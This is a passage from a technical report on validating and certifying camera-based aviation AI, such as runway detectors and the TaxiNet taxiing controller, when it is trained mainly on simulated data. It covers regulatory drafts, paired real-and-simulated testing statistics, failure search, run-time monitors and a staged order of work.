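| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft, comments closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised, trained offline |
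| Report on reinforcement learning and ED-324 | Draft, due 30 June 2027 | Reinforcement learning |

A company certifying a runway detector would therefore have a fairly clear process to follow, even before the rules are final, but a company certifying a civil flight controller trained like Swift or MonoRace would have only drafts to follow.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

In June 2026, the FAA released *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report on research that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. The researchers evaluated existing ways to verify AI systems and concluded that certification processes need significant advances. They recommend new standards and processes specifically for AI, but the report itself sets no rules.

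They also examined run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor checks the AI during flight and can switch to a safer alternative. For example, a monitor could reject a camera-based position that differs too much from the GPS position. The developer would then have to prove less about the runway detector and more about the monitor, which can be a much simpler program. Simulation would still matter because the developer has to know how often the monitor would miss a dangerous error or interrupt a good approach.

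The UK left EASA at the end of 2020, and its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) now makes its own rules. The CAA has published general principles for AI, but no UK document appears to specify how accurate a digital twin must be before developers may train or test an AI controller in it. Project Bluebird's team is therefore working out in its assurance case what evidence a regulator might want.

### What each project has to agree

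EASA writes in the concept paper that experts must judge the completeness of data case by case, using several methods. Acceptable levels for many of the model's scores also depend on the use. For a model trained mainly on synthetic data, the company and the regulator would have to agree on at least these questions:

- How many real test cases does the model need, and from how many airports, aircraft or sectors?
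- Which conditions may the company test only in simulation?
- What distribution should the simulated data follow, and what real evidence supports it?
- How large a difference between synthetic and real scores is acceptable?
- Who checks the simulator, and does each new version need another check?

EASA's preference for real test data is hard to apply to closed-loop tests, because they have no fixed test set. The developer can fix the starting situations and keep them secret, as Carvell and colleagues did with their examination, but the simulator generates everything after the AI controller's first instruction. Regulators accept simulation as major evidence when flight tests cannot provide enough, as they did for ACAS Xa, but its designers had decades of radar recordings to build the simulated encounters from.

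In a certification project, EASA can record such questions and their answers in a document called a Certification Review Item. Settling them case by case makes sense while so little is known. Even the runway studies have conflicting findings about X-Plane, so a universal minimum for image realism would be arbitrary today. But these agreements usually stay between EASA and the company, so the next developer has to start again.

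Case-by-case agreement also makes it easier to pick a favourable measure after seeing the results. The pass rate in the PASS realism test, for example, depended on how the team grouped the airports and which images it left out. EASA warns of this danger in the concept paper and tells developers to set requirements for their statistical methods before choosing them. Companies and regulators could apply the same rule to the whole simulator by agreeing on the real recordings, measures and tolerances before anyone runs the comparison.

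## How to validate a model trained mainly on synthetic data

Agreeing on measures in advance is of little use if one simulator supplies both the training data and the test data. Suppose a simulator never draws the aircraft's own shadow. A network trained and tested on its images can get a perfect score and still fail when the shadow appears in real images. Testing on more images from the same simulator would make the developer more confident without revealing the problem.

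Thales' *Evaluating Synthetic Data's Effectiveness* (2025) shows how much synthetic test data can overstate a model's performance on real data, though in a defence task unrelated to aviation. Thales trained small networks to recognise a target object in acoustic images. A network trained only on synthetic images scored 0.98 on synthetic test images and 0.17 on real ones. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall.

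Much of that drop probably came from the confidence cut-off for reporting a target, which Thales could set only on synthetic images in this experiment. On a measure that does not depend on the cut-off, the same network scored 0.72 on real images. When Thales added 11 real targets to the training data and set the cut-off on real images, the score that depends on the cut-off rose from 0.17 to 0.75, although the other fell from 0.72 to 0.55. These numbers are rough because Thales had only 28 real targets in total. A developer who had tested only on synthetic images would have seen the score of 0.98 but not the drop on real images.

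### Evidence from outside the simulator

Testing in a second simulator can expose a model that has learned the quirks of the first, as the LARD 2.0 comparisons did for the detector trained on X-Plane. But two simulators can use the same satellite photographs, airport database or textbook equations, and their builders can overlook the same things. If each simulator leaves out 10% of the hazards that matter, the share missing from both is 1% if the omissions are unrelated, but still 10% if they are the same.

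Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers cannot simply assume that programs written separately by different teams fail independently, and that experiments cannot establish this independence at very low failure rates. There is no obvious reason why simulators should be different.

A better check is a set of real test cases that the developers have never used. It does not depend on any simulator, but it covers only recorded conditions, and it becomes less reliable if the team also uses it to choose between models, as Rüter did. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a detector on the same 200 real images. Each version would find 90% of runways in the long run, but they make mistakes on different images. By luck alone, the best version will typically score about 94%. A team that picks that version and reports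 its score overstates the detector's performance by about 4 percentage points.

Recordings from ordinary operations are much more plentiful. A developer can run a taxiing or landing system on thousands of recorded videos and compare its position estimates with the aircraft's actual positions. But, like the replayed traffic in the UK twin, the recordings do not change in response to the system's decisions. A program can reconstruct what the camera would have seen on a different path, but the test then depends on a simulator again. Recordings are therefore good evidence of how accurate individual estimates are, but weaker evidence of how the system would perform over a whole approach or taxi run.

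### How many trials without a failure

Real tests avoid the circularity, but there are never enough of them to demonstrate very low failure rates. If a system fails in a share p of independent trials, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team needs 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the team needs about 4,740 in total. The trials must also resemble operation and be independent of each other, so 2,995 runs on one taxiway in one week would not qualify.

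For failures that could destroy an airliner, designers usually aim for no more than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. If the 38 million scheduled flights of 2025 lasted two hours each on average, the world's airlines would need about 40 years to fly that many hours. A change to the software could mean starting the test again. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that testing is also impractical for showing the reliability of life-critical software in general. It adds that reliability models that extrapolate from the faults fixed during testing do not avoid the problem.

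A developer with enough computers could simulate the 3 billion hours, but the bound would apply only to the failure rate in the simulator. So nobody can establish a rate of one in a billion for a neural network by counting failures. The aircraft's designers have to assume the network will fail much more often and make sure its failures are not catastrophic.

### Combining many simulated tests with a few real ones

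For failure rates of a few per cent, real tests can correct a simulation. The team runs a large number of simulated tests and chooses some of the scenarios at random to repeat in reality. Then

estimate = simulated failure rate + average of (real outcome − simulated outcome) over the pairs

where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. Suppose a taxiing system fails in 2% of 100,000 simulated runs, and the team repeats 400 of the scenarios with a real aircraft:

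| | Fails in simulation | Succeeds in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in reality | 6 | 4 |
| Succeeds in reality | 2 | 388 |

The difference is +1 in four pairs, −1 in two and 0 in the other 394, so the average is 2/400, or 0.5%. The estimated real-world failure rate is 2% + 0.5% = 2.5%.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the pairs. The standard deviation of the differences is √(6/400 − 0.005²) = 0.122. Dividing by √400 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. The real tests alone, with 10 failures in 400, also give an estimate of 2.5%, but with an uncertainty of plus or minus 1.5 points. Adding the 100,000 simulations to the 400 real tests therefore gives about the same precision as 650 real tests alone.

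The gain is small for so many simulations because they reduce only the part of the uncertainty that the simulator predicts. Even a million simulations would leave the uncertainty at 1.2 points. To halve it, the team would need 1,600 pairs or a simulator whose results differed from reality a quarter as often.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for the best possible gain. With n pairs and k further simulations, the variance is that of the real tests alone multiplied by

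1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. (Reaching it requires giving the simulated outcomes a suitable weight.) In the taxiing example ρ is 0.66, and the best weight would reduce the uncertainty only from 1.2 to 1.15 points. With a correlation of 0.95, it would be about 0.5.

Results from robotics and driving vary as this formula predicts. Luo and colleagues measured how close self-driving cars came to other vehicles at intersections, where a detailed simulator's results correlated very well with real ones. Their 138 pairs were as informative as 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulator did not reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the same estimate as in the taxiing example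 to a robot arm that picks up objects. With 60 pairs, the method saved over 25% of the real trials at a correlation of 0.72, over 20% at 0.59 and none when there was no correlation. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also uses this estimate for robots. A team could calculate the correlation from its first few dozen pairs and use it to decide whether to run more simulations.

The 1.2-point figure is rough because it depends on only six disagreements. Four runs failed only in reality, but by chance the number could have been one or nine, which would have changed the estimate to 1.75% or 3.75%. If no pair had disagreed, the calculation would give an uncertainty below 0.1 points, even though by the 3/n rule up to 0.75% of runs could still fail only in reality. Badithela and colleagues use wider intervals that remain valid for small samples. They warn that a common approximate method, based on the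 same idea as *Sim2Val*, can produce intervals that contain the true value less often than they should.

Paired tests also need a record of why each run failed. In the example, the six runs that failed in both settings might have failed in the simulator because of a shadow and on the aircraft because of a loose cable. The estimate would be just as accurate, but fixing the simulated failures would not fix the real ones. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven learned simulators on robot tasks and found that agreement on outcomes did not guarantee that a robot failed in the same way.

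### From image errors to leaving the taxiway

TaxiNet, a research prototype from Boeing, is a neural network that helps keep an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway or runway. It uses the image from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A conventional controller turns these two numbers into a steering command.

A network that misjudges an aircraft's heading in 4 images out of 100 has the same average accuracy whether the errors are scattered or consecutive, but the aircraft drifts further if they are consecutive. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), the aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and the network receives one image per second. If the aircraft is pointing 5 degrees to the left but the network estimates that it is straight, the controller does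 nothing and the aircraft drifts 0.44 metres before the next image. One such error is harmless, but four in a row cause a drift of 1.7 metres, which exceeds Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres for TaxiNet.

Errors can also be most common where they do the most harm. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, sorted TaxiNet's position estimates for 11,108 images into five classes:

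| True position | Images | Correct class | Reported as on the centreline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | 84% |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |

The network's overall accuracy is 62%, but it performs worst when the aircraft is close to the edge. The researchers attribute this to training mainly on images from the centreline.

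They then replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities like this one, plus another for the angle, and combined it with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement. From the published tables and rules, one can work out the chance of leaving the taxiway in three steps, starting on the centreline and pointing straight:

1. There is a 27% chance that errors make the controller turn right. The aircraft is then right of the centreline and pointing right.
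2. From there, there is a 20% chance that errors make the controller go straight on instead of turning back, which takes the aircraft to the far right.
3. From there, the chance of going straight on again is 17%, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

Multiplying these gives 0.9%. The mirror-image route to the left has a probability of less than 0.006%, about 160 times lower, mainly because TaxiNet recognises 96% of cases in which the aircraft points left but only 52% of those in which it points right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest the camera's position as a possible cause. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) also found an asymmetry, caused by the camera's wider view of the runway when the aircraft starts on the left.

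These probabilities describe a very simplified aircraft and are not estimates for a real one. They may also understate the danger of repeated errors, because the model draws a new, independent error at every step, while a real shadow stays in view for many images and can cause similar errors in each. A closed-loop simulation with rendered images can include this effect if the simulator draws the shadow.

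### Searching simulations for failures

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran TaxiNet in closed loop in X-Plane. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position, which could be up to 8 metres off the centreline. The system had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It succeeded in only 55% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9%.

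The team plotted the results against each condition and found several causes. The network failed consistently in the early morning, and it steered off the runway where a crossing runway hid the markings. Its performance was erratic on clear afternoons. The team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, and the erratic behaviour disappeared when they switched shadows off in X-Plane. When they gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, it passed all the runs that had failed, which showed that the network, not the controller, was responsible for those failures.

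Random runs were enough here because failures were common. When failures are rarer, a program can direct the search by scoring each run. The score could be, for example, 1.5 metres minus the largest deviation, so a 1.2-metre deviation scores 0.3 and a 4-metre deviation scores −2.5. In the cross-entropy method, the program keeps the lowest-scoring runs, draws new conditions similar to theirs, and repeats the process. After about 1,200 runs on a retrained TaxiNet, 79% of the program's starting points were between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, around the crossing.

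Such a search favours bad conditions, so it does not measure how often the system fails. The reweighting described for collision avoidance can correct for this if the team knows how common each condition is. Finding no failures is also weak evidence that none exist, since the search may have missed one or the simulator may be unable to produce it.

Fremont and colleagues used their findings to retrain the network. Training on new images from a wide range of conditions raised the success rate to 82%, and a set with extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway raised it to 86%. But the second network did worse than the first on the rest of the runway. When they trained the first network further with added images of the crossing, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. A team therefore has to repeat all of its tests after fixing one failure. Both the retraining and the tests also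 used X-Plane, so the circularity objection applies to the improvement.

Mathematical proofs have the same limit. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a small network to produce the images a camera would see, so that verification software can check whole ranges of positions and lighting at once. They acknowledge that a guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that this network is faithful. Because the network learned from simulated images, it can at best be faithful to the simulator. For taxiing, they tested only how well it reproduces images. Their proofs concern a car's emergency braking, and even for that task they first look for failures with random runs, because these take little computation and find most of the failures.

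Another kind of proof assumes that the network's errors stay within a stated bound. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this for a taxiing controller, with bounds that cover different shares of the observed errors. The share has to be very high, because even if the bound covers 99.9% of images and the errors are independent, about a quarter of five-minute taxi runs with one image per second will include an image whose error falls outside it.

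Boeing also tested automated taxiing on a real aircraft in 2025, when a Cessna Caravan taxied at a NASA facility in California while pilots monitored it (Boeing, 2025). Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that the systems in these demonstrations used machine learning and that Boeing was working with EASA to establish what regulators should require. Boeing gives no figures for how closely the Caravan followed the centreline, so outsiders can't compare the results with those from X-Plane.

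### Monitors that take over from the network

Since testing cannot rule out rare failures, a taxiing system also needs run-time assurance, with a monitor that can stop the aircraft or alert the pilot. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) lists several kinds of monitor. One checks whether the network's outputs are within fixed limits, another whether they contradict each other, and a third whether the aircraft is where it should be. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that a demonstration with several different monitors kept a taxiing aircraft safe despite defects in its network. The website Assured Autonomy describes the defect in its videos as simulated. The demonstration shows that the monitors can work, but engineers who simulate a defect already know what the monitors should look for.

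Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a monitor that checks TaxiNet's internal activity for patterns that often accompany errors. It accepted 82% of the images. On those, the network's accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for angle. These gains more than halve the probability of the three-step route off the right side, from 0.9% to 0.4%.

When the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of consecutive rejections. With a limit of ten and independent images, this would happen about 3 times in 100 million. But if a shadow caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine, so the system would stop far more often than calculated. Stopping is safe on a taxiway but would delay the traffic behind.

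The same mistake is more dangerous when a team multiplies failure rates. Suppose 1% of taxi runs take place in fog. The network and the monitor each fail in 10% of those runs, and neither fails in other conditions. Each then fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs overall, and multiplying those rates suggests that both fail together once in a million runs. They actually do so once in 10,000, even if their failures within fog are independent, because both fail only in fog. A monitor that compares GPS with an airport map is much less likely to share the camera's weaknesses. It is also simple to check, which matters because Collins Aerospace asks whether monitors and backups will really be easier to verify than the network they protect.

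### An order of work

The following order suits a camera-based taxiing system trained mainly in a simulator. The steps that need the fewest resources come first, and each step depends on the ones before it.

| Step | Claim it supports | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the ODD and the required behaviour | The later tests measure the right thing | The aircraft will meet conditions that the requirements do not cover |
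| 2. Check the simulator for this use | The network makes similar errors in simulation and in reality | Errors on real images are clearly larger, or last longer, than on matching simulated ones |
| 3. Run paired tests | The failure rate is below a stated limit | The upper end of the uncertainty range is above the limit |
| 4. Search for failures | The team has dealt with the failures its simulator can produce | There is a realistic failure that the team can neither fix nor exclude from the ODD |
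| 5. Run in shadow mode | The network's estimates are good enough on live images | A run of errors would have taken the aircraft beyond its limit |
| 6. Enforce limits in flight and on the ground | An error ends in a stop or a handover, not an accident | The monitor misses a dangerous error or fails for the same reason as the network |
| 7. Monitor the system in service | The earlier results still apply | Failures exceed the limit, or a new kind of dangerous failure appears |

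In the first step, the team might require the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline in all but 1 in 1,000 daytime taxi runs on dry taxiways with painted lines. At this stage, the team should also choose the airports for the final real-world test and keep images of them from the developers.

For the second step, the team can park an aircraft at measured positions, photograph the taxiway and render the same views in the simulator. Comparing the network's errors on each pair is more useful than measuring how alike the images look. Keane and colleagues distinguish a digital twin's accuracy, or how closely it matches recorded data, from its fidelity, which includes whether anything relevant is missing. An average error could confirm accuracy even if the simulator lacked shadows, so the photographs should include sunny afternoons. The team also has to check how the simulated aircraft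 responds to steering.

The paired tests should use scenarios drawn at random from the ODD, not the ones that are easiest to arrange. If the safety pilot takes over, the run counts as a failure. In the earlier example, an estimated 2.5% of runs failed, so that system would have to go back to the developers. Even a good result would not be enough to proceed straight to service, because 400 real runs without a failure still leave an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate, more than seven times the limit of 1 in 1,000.

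Failures found by deliberate searching should stay out of that estimate, but the team should check whether some of them also occur on the real aircraft. If TaxiNet failed in the simulator whenever the aircraft's shadow was in view but handled real shadows correctly, the team would need to correct the simulator before retraining the network.

Shadow operation, in which the system runs while pilots steer, can supply the missing numbers. If 20 airliners each make five taxi runs a day this way, they complete 2,995 runs in a month, though runs at the same airports in the same weather are not independent. The team can replay the errors recorded on each run in the simulator to see where they would have taken the aircraft. But pilots stay near the centreline, so shadow operation produces few images from the positions where TaxiNet was least accurate. Some test runs should therefore start well off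 the centreline.

Engineers can test the monitor by feeding it false position estimates, including slow drifts and errors in fog. The monitor must also respond in time. With the 5-degree error described earlier, an aircraft that has just passed the 1.5-metre limit takes another 15 seconds to get 8 metres off the centreline, which is enough time to stop. An aircraft about to touch down cannot stop, so a landing system's monitor has to detect the error early enough for the crew to climb away. The network itself therefore has to meet stricter requirements.

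Before the system enters service, the team needs to write a rule for when to suspend it. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 5,000 taxi runs should include about five failures. At that rate, eleven or more would occur by chance only about one time in 70, so it would be reasonable to stop and investigate at eleven. Even one failure that the monitor missed should stop operations.

A new camera, a retrained network or a new airport can invalidate the earlier results. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) check for this by calculating a safety guarantee from data in one environment, then using data from a new one to estimate the probability that the model behind the guarantee still holds there. They have tried this only on two simple simulated tasks, including one in which a car has to build up speed to climb a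 hill. Until somebody tests such a method on aircraft, it is safer to repeat the steps from the second onwards at the new airport, with pilots steering.
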